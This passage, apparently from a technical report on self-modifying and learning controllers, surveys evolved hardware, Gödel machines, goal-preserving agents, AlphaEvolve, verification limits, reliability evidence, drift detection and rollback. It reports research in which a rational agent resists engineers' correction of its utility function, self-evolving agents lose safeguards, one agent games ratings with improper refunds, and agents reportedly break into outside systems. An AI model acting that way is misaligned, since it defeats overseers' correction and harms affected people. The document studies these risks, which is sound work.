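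Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. According to *Evolvable hardware*, a later retelling, 1,800 bits determined the layout of that corner, so about 10⁵⁴² circuits were possible. He searched them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. A computer loaded each of 50 random strings of bits onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the string by how much the circuit's output differed between tones. It then made 50 new strings by combining parts of the high-scoring ones and flipping a few bits at random. After about 3,500 rounds, which took some ten days of playing tones, the circuit distinguished them well.

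Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding cells at a constant value and checking whether it still worked. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account, says that the circuit used only 37 of the 100 cells. Five cells had no path for a signal to reach the output, yet holding any of them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the chip's power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

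Engineers normally give such a chip a clock, so that its cells change only at fixed moments and can represent ones and zeros. Thompson left the clock out, and the search found a circuit that depended on the physical behaviour of that particular chip. The same design did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. The test measured performance on only one chip, so it did not penalise designs that relied on effects that vary between chips. The 1,800 bits were a complete record of the design, but nobody could tell from them how the circuit worked.

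Later analysis answered some engineering questions about the circuit but did not fully explain it. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, evolved hardware has not found mainstream use. However, engineers have used the differences between chips to give each one its own identity code.

### Changing only after a proof

Thompson's search kept whatever scored well in a test. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* proposes a design with a much stricter standard, in which a computer changes its code only after proving that the change is useful.

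The computer starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program, the proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe the hardware, all of the starting code (including the proof searcher), what the designer knows about the surroundings, and a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward does. The searcher checks proposed rewrites, each paired with a possible proof about it. When it finds a valid proof that installing a rewrite now gives more expected utility than continuing to search, the computer installs that rewrite.

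Schmidhuber bases his claim that each rewrite is globally optimal on that last comparison. A system that took the first small improvement might miss a better one, but here the proof must show that looking further is not worthwhile. The rewrite may even remove the proof searcher, as Schmidhuber notes in a short history of the field, *2006* (2007).

The guarantee depends on the axioms being accurate. Suppose one axiom is that a cooling pump delivers 10 litres a second, and the machine proves that it can save energy by starting the pump later on hot days. If wear has cut the flow to 6 litres a second, the proof is still valid, but the building overheats. The proof doesn't catch a flawed objective either. The signal controller that kept side-street drivers waiting could install new code that provably lowers the average delay but makes those drivers wait even longer.

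Proofs about large programs are also hard to find, and nobody is known to have built a full Gödel machine for practical use. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's machine but uses tests instead of proofs, so its method is much closer to Thompson's. It is a coding agent (a language model with software tools) that edits its own code, tries each version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on one set of problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

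### When an agent keeps its goals

Both methods need a fixed measure of what counts as better, but a system that can edit its code might also be able to edit that measure. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) argued that, under some usual assumptions, an agent will not choose to edit the measure even if it can. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that the agent's choice depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

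A hypothetical heating controller scores 1 for each hour in which the room is at 20 °C and 0 for any other hour, and its current policy succeeds in 80 per cent of hours. If each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the expected total score is 0.8/(1 − 0.9), or 8. Now suppose the controller can replace its scoring rule with one that gives 1 at any temperature. After that edit, heating no longer affects its score, and the room is at 20 °C in only 10 per cent of hours.

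| Kind of agent | Scoring rule it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value without the edit | Value with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The rule in force at the time | Either the present or the new one | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present rule | The present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present rule | The one that the edit would produce | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because every later hour will then score 1. The ignorant agent overlooks how the edit would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to the edit and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the edit. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy under its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally under that function.

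But an agent that protects its goals also protects any errors in them. If engineers notice that the utility function leaves out pedestrians and try to replace it, the realistic agent calculates that the replacement will lower its score under the old function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it will resist the change. They add that such an agent may stop exploring, or stop learning what people want, if it expects either activity to lower its score.

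The theorem applies to perfectly rational agents that know what each edit will do. It does not cover an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the input, as the heating controller would if it warmed the thermometer instead of the room. It also has little bearing on controllers now in service. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't count as self-modification in this framework, because the rule that updates the policy stays fixed.

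### Edits that outrun the data

A system may keep its goals but lose the ability to learn from new evidence. An edit can raise its current score while weakening the conditions it needs to learn reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the utility–learning tension.

One of their examples uses polynomials. A controller might scale each sensor reading to lie between −1 and 1, then call it normal or faulty according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can divide the range at one point, and each extra degree allows one more division. The system can add degrees whenever this improves the fit to its records. With ten records, degree 9 is enough to match any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the system will classify the next reading correctly. If an engineer then corrects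 one wrong label, the system can bend the curve to fit that record without learning anything general from the correction.

The VC dimension of a family of models is the largest number of records that it can match in this way, however the records are labelled. For these polynomials, it is the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues consider all the models that a system could reach through its own edits, given its rule for accepting them. They prove that the system can be guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this collection has a finite VC dimension.

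They propose two gates for each edit. The new model must belong to a collection, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. It must also reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the real improvement required and ε allows for chance:

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

Here n is the number of validation cases and δ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, K is 10, δ is 0.05 and τ is 0.01, an edit must cut the measured error by about 8 percentage points with 10,000 validation cases, or just under 2 points with a million. The gates would reject many small but useful edits unless the operator had a great deal of data.

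The guarantee also assumes that the data are drawn independently from an unchanging source, but the actions of a signal controller or route app change the data it receives. The gates work only if the system cannot edit them or another safeguard protects them.

A system may still learn successfully without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that a system's own edits will push it past the limit also relies on the unusual assumption that the system's utility function directly rewards greater capacity.

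The same three researchers applied the idea to human correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They trained one small model for a fixed number of updates and another for more than twice as many. Accuracy on ordinary test data was almost identical, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. They then gave both models the same corrective training, and the longer-trained model's gain on fresh cases was 11.8 per cent smaller.

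The gains were tiny, about 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points, and the reported spread around each was several times the difference between them. Neither model edited its own code, since the experiment varied only the amount of training. The experiment, which the researchers call a toy study, illustrates the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence that the mechanism matters in practice.

### A scheduling rule that people could read

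Automatic program search has already changed software that runs at very large scale. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in a 2025 white paper, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each result automatically and builds on the best ones. This loop is much like Thompson's, but it produces source code.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, many of its processors can sit idle because no new job will fit. AlphaEvolve started from the existing rule for ranking machines and tested variants in a simulator that used records of past workloads. It found a short formula based on how much of a machine's free processor capacity and memory a job would use.

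Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across the whole fleet. According to DeepMind, it recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind preferred it to a neural-network policy partly because people can read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

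AlphaEvolve searched for the formula in a simulator, people decided to install it, and the installed formula does not keep rewriting itself, so this was not self-modification in service. AlphaEvolve came closer to improving itself when it sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of language models it relies on. That cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, but people still ran the training and decided when to release the new models.

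### Self-evolving agents that became less safe

Researchers call a language-model agent self-evolving when its experience changes something it reuses later. This can be the model's parameters, stored memories, software tools or the workflow, which is the order of the agent's steps. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored a summary of the strategies it had used. They then asked it for harmful code, first without those memories and then with them. To test the effect of workflow changes, they let an optimiser revise an agent's steps 20 times to improve its results on programming exercises, and made a similar comparison.

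| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The reminder was for the memory agent to treat its memories only as references, and for the workflow agent to pay attention to safety when combining answers. It helped, but neither agent returned to its earlier level.

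The new workflow produced three separate answers and combined them. This is a reasonable way to improve code, but when a request was harmful, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. A reviewer who checked each step separately could easily have judged the workflow harmless and approved it.

Safety also declined in models that retrained themselves on tasks they had generated. It fell gradually over a run of 200 training steps. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original rate.

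Memory could cause a more sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. The logs showed that it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then made a habit of giving refunds to earn good ratings.

To test how agents create and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them pairs of related tasks. An agent could write a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Across eight language models, an average of 65.5 per cent of cases ended unsafely. In some of these the tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

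These results are good evidence that ordinary work can weaken an agent's safeguards, but much weaker evidence about how often an agent doing such work will cause harm. The memory and workflow tests used deliberately harmful requests, some other tests used handwritten memories or planted malicious code, and the refund case was a simulation with ten test questions at each check.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, points out that a single successful path is enough to establish an attack. A success rate under attack therefore does not measure how often harmless updates add up to drift. Chen and colleagues describe one "possible mechanism" for such drift, in which an agent repeatedly keeps updates that worked locally and its selection rule omits a relevant safety limit. They do not claim that usefulness and safety are always opposed. Measuring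 how often drift occurs would require long records of agents doing normal work, with the same safety checks repeated throughout.

### How close this comes to physical equipment

No grid, signal or building controller is publicly known to rewrite its own program or learning rule in service. By 1995, Thompson had evolved a hardware controller connected directly to a small robot's sensors and motors, but this remained a research project. The self-tuning controller at EcoEléctrica changes its parameters within a structure engineers chose. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule affects real machines only by choosing where computing jobs run.

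Recent surveys of the wider field differ. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from prototypes to deployed systems, while Chen and colleagues say that deployed language models remain largely static. Both can be right, because an agent can change its memory, tools or workflow without changing its model.

OpenAI's own investigation concluded that language-model agents it was testing had likely broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Chen and colleagues caution that self-evolution need not have been the cause. The incident shows that agents can act well outside their intended task on real networks, whether or not they have rewritten themselves.

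Home assistants may be the most direct route to physical equipment, since they can operate door locks and reuse what they remember about a household. The refund experiment suggests a risk that an assistant repeatedly praised for unlocking the door quickly would learn to skip a check. Nobody is known to have reported such a case, but a manufacturer could look for the problem by repeating its safety tests after months of simulated household use, with the accumulated memories in place.

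## Why a changing controller is hard to predict and audit

A manufacturer that repeats its safety tests on a home assistant learns how the assistant behaves on the day of the test. The people responsible for a controller usually also need to know what it will do next, why it took a past action, and whether it is still the approved system. With a frozen model, confirming that it is still the approved system takes seconds. Predicting and explaining its actions is hard, but the answers stay valid until the next release. If the controller keeps changing, any of these answers can be out of date after the next update.

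### Bounding what a frozen controller will do

A simulation follows one starting point at a time, so it can miss one that leads to an unsafe state. Reachability analysis covers a range of starting points at once. At each control step, it computes a range containing every output the policy could give, then a range containing every state the plant could reach as a result. If none of the ranges of states includes an unsafe one, the controller is safe from every starting point covered, for the period analysed, provided the equations describing the plant are right.

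The heated tank from earlier shows the main difficulty. Its temperature above the surroundings follows next y = 0.9y + 0.2u. Suppose a frozen controller aims for 10 degrees by setting

u = 5 + 2·(10 − y)

Putting this into the tank's equation gives next y = 0.5y + 5, so any deviation from 10 degrees halves each minute. A tank that starts between 8 and 12 degrees will be between 9 and 11 a minute later.

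A crude tool might bound the controller and the tank separately. For temperatures between 8 and 12, the power lies between 1 and 9. The tool then combines the highest temperature with the highest power, which the controller never does, and gets a range of 7.4 to 12.6. Its calculated deviation grows by 30 per cent a minute while the real one halves, so after four minutes the tool can no longer rule out 15 degrees. Better tools track how the power depends on the temperature, or split the starting range into small pieces and analyse each one, but both methods need more computing time.

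The yearly competition described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the best tools can manage. Four tools attempted 12 problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the periods to be analysed ran from 0.4 to 40 seconds. One problem was to prove that a small four-rotor aircraft with 12 state variables would reach the right altitude and stay there within a five-second period. One tool took 33 seconds of computing to prove this. Another took 58 minutes and split the range of starting states into 1,024 pieces. A third succeeded only with a range a hundred times narrower in each direction.

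No tool solved the 40-second spacecraft docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the problem's nonlinear safety rule. In one tool, the calculated range grew rapidly even though simulated runs looked stable, much as the crude range does for the tank. The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary robot-navigation controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole ranges of states instead of single points.

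A proof also depends on the timing of the control loop. Three of four tools modeled a pendulum controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it met its target. The fourth modeled it as acting continuously and found that it failed. A slower computer or network could therefore invalidate a proof even if the policy stays the same.

An update to the policy also invalidates the proof. If learning raised the multiplier in the tank controller from 2 to 10, each deviation would come back a minute later with the opposite sign and 10 per cent larger. In this simple case, engineers could prove beforehand that every multiplier from 0 to 9 is stable and let the controller learn within that range. Finding a safe range for thousands of weights that all change together is much harder. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and colleagues showed that a verifier can reuse part of its earlier work when a network has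 changed slightly, but they did not analyse networks connected to a plant.

An hour of verification is a short delay for a model that a vendor retrains every month, but a controller that updates itself every few seconds will have changed again before the proof is finished. A regional grid also has far more than 12 state variables, and nobody can write down its customers' behaviour as exact equations.

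### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. One example is "for some reading, it orders a voltage change of more than ten steps". People sometimes say that the theorem makes self-modifying programs impossible to verify.

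The proof shows that such an algorithm could also determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible. Suppose program S has the property, and a program that never gives any output lacks it. (If the silent program has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program P, we can build a new one that runs P and, if P stops, then behaves exactly like S. The new program has the property if P stops and lacks it if P runs forever, so checking it for the property would determine whether P stops.

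The theorem rules out only an algorithm that handles every possible program and never answers "don't know". Engineers can still build a verifier that gives up on hard cases or accepts only a restricted class of programs. One such class consists of single passes through neural networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) cites earlier work on whether the outputs of such a network can fall in a given region, where linear constraints define both the allowed inputs and the region. This problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm can always settle it, but the time needed may grow very quickly with the size of the network.

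If the same kind of network runs in a control loop with no time limit, the question becomes undecidable again. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this even for a plant that only passes the controller's output back as the next state. Their network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. On each pass, it carries out one step of a machine that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine stops, so none can determine in general whether the loop ever reaches a given state. For certain plants, a search will eventually find a bad state if the loop can reach one, but it may run forever if the loop can't.

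This construction needs unlimited time and exact numbers that can grow without limit. A real controller stores numbers with finite precision, and engineers can limit their question to the next ten minutes. So neither result shows that a particular substation's controller cannot be verified. For a self-modifying controller, what matters is whether it stays in a class of systems that the tools can handle. If it changes only the weights of a fixed network, it stays in that class, and engineers can in principle check each version. A controller that may rewrite itself into any program leaves the class unless something restricts the rewrites, as the proof requirement does in a Gödel machine.

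### Three million hours without a failure

Where proof is impractical, engineers rely on tests and operating records. Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn), which equals 5 per cent when λ = 2.996/n. So after n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To show that a controller fails no more than once per million hours, engineers need three million hours without a failure, which would take one unit 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA by Butler and Finelli, found more generally that life-critical software would need exorbitant amounts of testing. IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to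 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

A version that is replaced every week runs for only 168 hours on each unit. One week without failures on one unit shows that the failure rate is probably below one in 56 hours, which is almost useless. If 10,000 units run for the same week without failures, they accumulate 1.68 million hours, and the rate is probably below one in 560,000 hours. About 18,000 units could support the claim of one failure per million hours in a week.

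That calculation treats every unit's hours as separate evidence. But 10,000 thermostats that run the same version through the same mild week have mostly repeated a single test. If the version fails only in hard frost, adding more units in a frost-free week won't reveal the fault, and because copies of one version share every design fault, they may all fail together in the first cold spell. Butler and Finelli questioned whether even separately written programs fail independently, because no experiment could justify that assumption at very high reliability.

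A rule of thumb from survey statistics is that results from N units with a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as results from N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent units. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the 10,000 units count as about 99 independent units, and the bound becomes one failure in roughly 5,500 hours. The rule is only approximate for events this rare. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, gives assessors a more careful way to check how far their doubts about independence should lower their confidence.

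### When old evidence still counts

Discarding years of records because of a small update seems wasteful, and assessors of critical systems already argue from past service, under names such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent" (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*). But it is hard to decide how much the old record is worth after an update. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) counts a thoroughly retrained component as a significant new version and treats the failure rates before and after retraining as two separate unknowns. The old record then helps only to the extent that the assessor has reason to believe the two rates are related.

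One such reason is a belief that the new version is better, the case that Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined. A newer calculation puts numbers on a similar belief. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has come through winter without a failure and now starts driving in summer. The assessor wants to claim that it will fail in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

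- 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because it has fewer dangerous conditions.

Many sets of prior probabilities fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the claim the least support. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Those winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 summer ones, so the old evidence counts for roughly an eighth as much as new evidence. The benefit levels off because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much even an endless winter record could add.

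In this example, the car stays the same while the season changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that retraining raises the same problem, but they leave changes to the system for future work. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), earlier research covered vehicles that change, on the assumption that they improve.

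Self-modification makes that assumption hard to defend. The voltage controller described earlier performed worse in winter because of what it had learned in summer. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent, a software agent that works through a computer's screen, completed tasks unsafely in 39.5 per cent of cases on one test before it modified itself and 55.3 per cent afterwards. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated how often the modified agent acted unsafely.

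Test results from before an update are easiest to defend when engineers can show which parts of the controller the update didn't change. If a traffic controller stores its morning and night plans in separate files and an update replaces only the night file, the tests of the morning plan still apply. A neural network usually isn't divided into separate parts like this.

Operators can also limit the harm while they gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators deploy vehicles in stages and use safe operation at each stage as evidence to support the next. This could suit a controller that stays the same for months, but one that changes every week might never get beyond the first stage.

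### Explaining a decision to an operator

Operators who cannot predict a controller may still want to know why it acted. Attribution methods estimate how much each reading contributed to an action. Other methods approximate the controller's policy with a simpler model that people can read, such as the decision trees used by Veith's group in Oldenburg. CISA and its partner agencies encourage owners to explore such tools, but say it is an open question whether they would be adequate for operational technology.

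There is little direct evidence on whether explanations help control-room operators, and experiments with other people are not encouraging. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked volunteers to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made the volunteers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Experienced operators know their plant far better than these volunteers knew their tasks, so they might do better, but they have much less time during a fault.

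Some explanations may not reflect changes in the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, and several popular attribution methods still highlighted much the same parts of each picture. An engineer who used one of these methods to check an update might see no difference between a working policy and a broken one.

Updates can also invalidate what operators have learned from experience. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate version of an AI can make the people using it perform worse. Users had learned when to distrust the old version, but the new one made mistakes in different situations. A controller that changes every night gives operators little chance to build that knowledge.

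CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature readings or what they observe themselves. Unlike knowledge of how one version behaves, these checks remain useful after an update, though they do not explain the AI's decision.

### Rebuilding one decision

After an incident, investigators want to reproduce the controller's choice by running it again on the same inputs. For a frozen model, they need the inputs, the version number and perhaps a random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. The agencies' advice on logging covers most of this. They recommend recording inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs to distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

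An online learner needs a much longer record, because the policy that made the decision may have existed for only a minute.

| What to record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they arrived, with times | A late or faulty reading may explain a decision that looks wrong against corrected data |
| Parameters and stored memory at that moment | The current policy may behave differently |
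| Every update, with its data, in order | It shows how the parameters came to have those values |
| Random seeds | The controller may have been trying an action at random |
| Versions of the software, learning rule and hardware | The same data can produce a slightly different policy on another machine |
| Actions of other controllers and operators | They shaped the conditions that the controller met and learned from |

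A small network with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes. Saving a copy every minute would use 2.1 terabytes a year for one controller, or 21,000 terabytes for 10,000 homes. Saving one copy a day and logging the data behind each update would need much less storage, with the daily copies using about 1.5 gigabytes a year per controller. Investigators could then start from the last copy before a decision and replay the updates that led up to it.

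The replay has to be exact, which is difficult because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. The difference usually stays tiny in a frozen model, but it can grow in a learner because each update builds on the previous one. Investigators can test the replay by continuing it to the point where the next day's copy was saved and comparing the result with that copy.

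One company's records may still not be enough to find the cause of a failure. When two route-guidance apps together push traffic past its stable limit, each company's log shows reasonable responses to the traffic its app detected, and investigators can find the cause only by combining the logs. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Investigators were still revising their explanation of the X-15-3 crash about fifty years later.

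### Is it still the approved system?

A cryptographic hash can show whether a frozen model has changed. The hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and in practice any alteration produces a different code. An online learner's hash changes at every update, so a different hash may reflect only normal learning.

Engineers can instead compare its behaviour with that of the approved copy. If the two choose the same action in all of 10,000 situations drawn at random from normal operation, the rule of 3/n gives 95 per cent confidence that they differ in no more than 0.03 per cent of such situations. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so up to about 32 of them could still differ. A random sample of normal operation will also contain few emergencies, where a difference would matter most.

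Wang and colleagues argue that even with a perfect match, tests of the current policy would not cover the learner that will produce the next one. Two controllers might act identically today even though one has started giving less weight to its engineers' corrections. The researchers propose giving a learner the same batch of corrections at intervals and measuring how much it responds. Engineers could run this test on a copy to avoid altering the working controller.

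Between tests, operators depend on drift detectors, which raise an alarm when measurements or predictions depart from their usual pattern. CISA and its partners cite statistical process control, a method from factory quality control, as an example. Its simplest form raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the average. A cumulative-sum detector is better at finding small, lasting changes. It adds up the amounts by which readings are more than half a standard deviation from the average in one direction, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

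The following figures come from standard formulas, for one reading every five minutes and a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

| Detector | Average time between false alarms | Average delay before it catches the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 31 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 39 hours | 52 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 8 | 33 days | About 80 minutes |

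Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about twenty times rarer and adds half an hour to the delay. A delay of eighty minutes may be acceptable for a heating schedule, but it is far too long for a controller that holds voltage steady.

If drift occurred once a year, even the best detector in the table would produce about 11 false alarms for each real one. An operator watching a hundred such signals would get three false alarms a day. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, and they advise owners to compare how often false alarms and real problems occur. The formulas also assume that each reading is independent of the last, but real temperatures and voltages change gradually, which usually makes false alarms more frequent unless engineers allow for it.

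Learning also makes it hard to define what the detector should treat as normal. If engineers fix the definition, the detector will flag useful adaptation as well as harmful drift. If the definition changes with the controller, the detector can miss slow drift. Suppose the cumulative-sum detector takes the previous day's average as normal, and the controller drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation each day. The daily change is too small to build up towards an alarm, yet after 100 days the controller has moved by ten standard deviations. Operators can run both kinds of detector, but someone must then judge whether each departure from the approved behaviour is an improvement.

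### Who is responsible for what it learned?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can control it and know enough to predict how it will behave. Once a machine's behaviour depends on what it learns in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict that behaviour, even in principle. Matthias argued that it would then be unjust to hold either responsible for it, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

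The main reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. Someone who keeps a dangerous animal cannot foresee everything it will do, but is still responsible for the decision to keep it and for the strength of the fence. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that complex technology does not make a gap inevitable. CISA and its partners similarly say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety in operational technology.

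This reply works well for the controllers in use today, since somebody approves at least the learning rule and its limits. It explains blame less well. A utility can agree to pay for any damage without having done anything wrong, and Matthias could say that this leaves the moral question open. There may also be too many candidates for blame. The vendor wrote the learning rule, the utility supplied the data, and another company's controller may have changed the conditions. Without a record of the updates, investigators may be unable to tell which of these caused the damage, and each company can blame the others.

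The agencies advise owners to define everyone's role clearly, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also advise owners to demand details of a product's AI features in the contract and to expect vendors to tell them about any sign that the AI could act inappropriately.

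## Why restoring an earlier version may not restore the earlier system

Rolling back a bad update means returning the system to an earlier version. A vendor with a frozen model keeps the old file, checks its hash and reinstalls it. This restores the model, but it restores the earlier system only if everything the model depends on has stayed the same. If the controller has been learning or acting in the meantime, some of those things have usually changed.

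### What to save besides the parameters

Suppose a heating controller that learns online went wrong in March, and its engineers restored its February parameters. The policy may still not behave as it did in February, because most networks receive readings that software has rescaled. The software subtracts an average and divides by a typical spread, and it often keeps updating both. In February the average was 18 °C and the spread 2 degrees, so a room at 20 °C reached the network as +1. By March the average had risen to 21 °C, so the same room now reaches it as −0.5. In February, −0.5 corresponded to 17 °C, so the restored policy heats the 20 °C room as if it were at 17 °C.

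The optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes, often also keeps a running average of recent changes to smooth out odd readings. A common setting carries over 90 per cent of that average at each step. If the rollback doesn't reset the average, it will keep moving the parameters in the direction they moved in March. At that setting, even if the new data required no change, the leftover average would move the parameters by a total of nine full steps.

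Stored experience can gradually undo a rollback. Many reinforcement learners save past readings, actions and rewards and retrain on random samples of them. A controller that acts every five minutes adds 288 records a day, so a store of 100,000 records goes back almost a year. Two weeks with a faulty sensor would leave about 4,000 false records, and the restored controller could relearn the same mistake from them. To prevent this, engineers have to restore an earlier copy of the store too, or find and delete the bad records.

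Settings such as temperature limits and reward weights are often stored apart from the model, in other files or on other servers, and need to be restored too. A language-model agent's stored memories also need to be restored. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, memories weakened an agent's safeguards while the model's parameters stayed the same, so reinstalling the model would not have restored the safeguards.

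Engineers usually also have to stop the learning until they know what went wrong, since the same learning rule and similar data may produce the same fault again. The old version may itself contain a security hole that the update closed, or require data in a format that the meters no longer send.

### What no backup contains

Restoring a backup returns the controller to its earlier state, but not the equipment it controls. For example, a faulty update might empty 10,000 home batteries by five in the afternoon, and the manufacturer might immediately restore the previous day's version. That version normally starts the evening with full batteries, and nobody may have tested it with every battery empty. If it responds by charging each one at 5 kilowatts, it adds 50 megawatts of demand during the grid's busiest hours.

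People and other controllers will also have adapted. Engineers approved the invented route-guidance app when it had 250 users. If they restore that version once the app has 750 users, traffic will still swing further each morning, because the limit for stability was 625. Drivers who abandoned a side street when its green lights became rare may not return after engineers restore the old timings. Another company may have trained its own model on the traffic that the faulty version produced.

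Staff who have watched an automatic plant for years may also have lost the skill to run it by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills fade without use, and that operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

Different skills fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. Even pilots who had practised little could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments quite well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small and running a power grid is a different job, but if the same holds in a control room, staff might remember how to open a breaker yet be slow to work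 out which one to open.

An organisation can also lose knowledge by contracting work out. After a router upgrade disrupted American air traffic in November 2009, a union for FAA technicians claimed that in-house specialists would have fixed the problem "many hours sooner", according to eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*, though the union had an interest in saying so.

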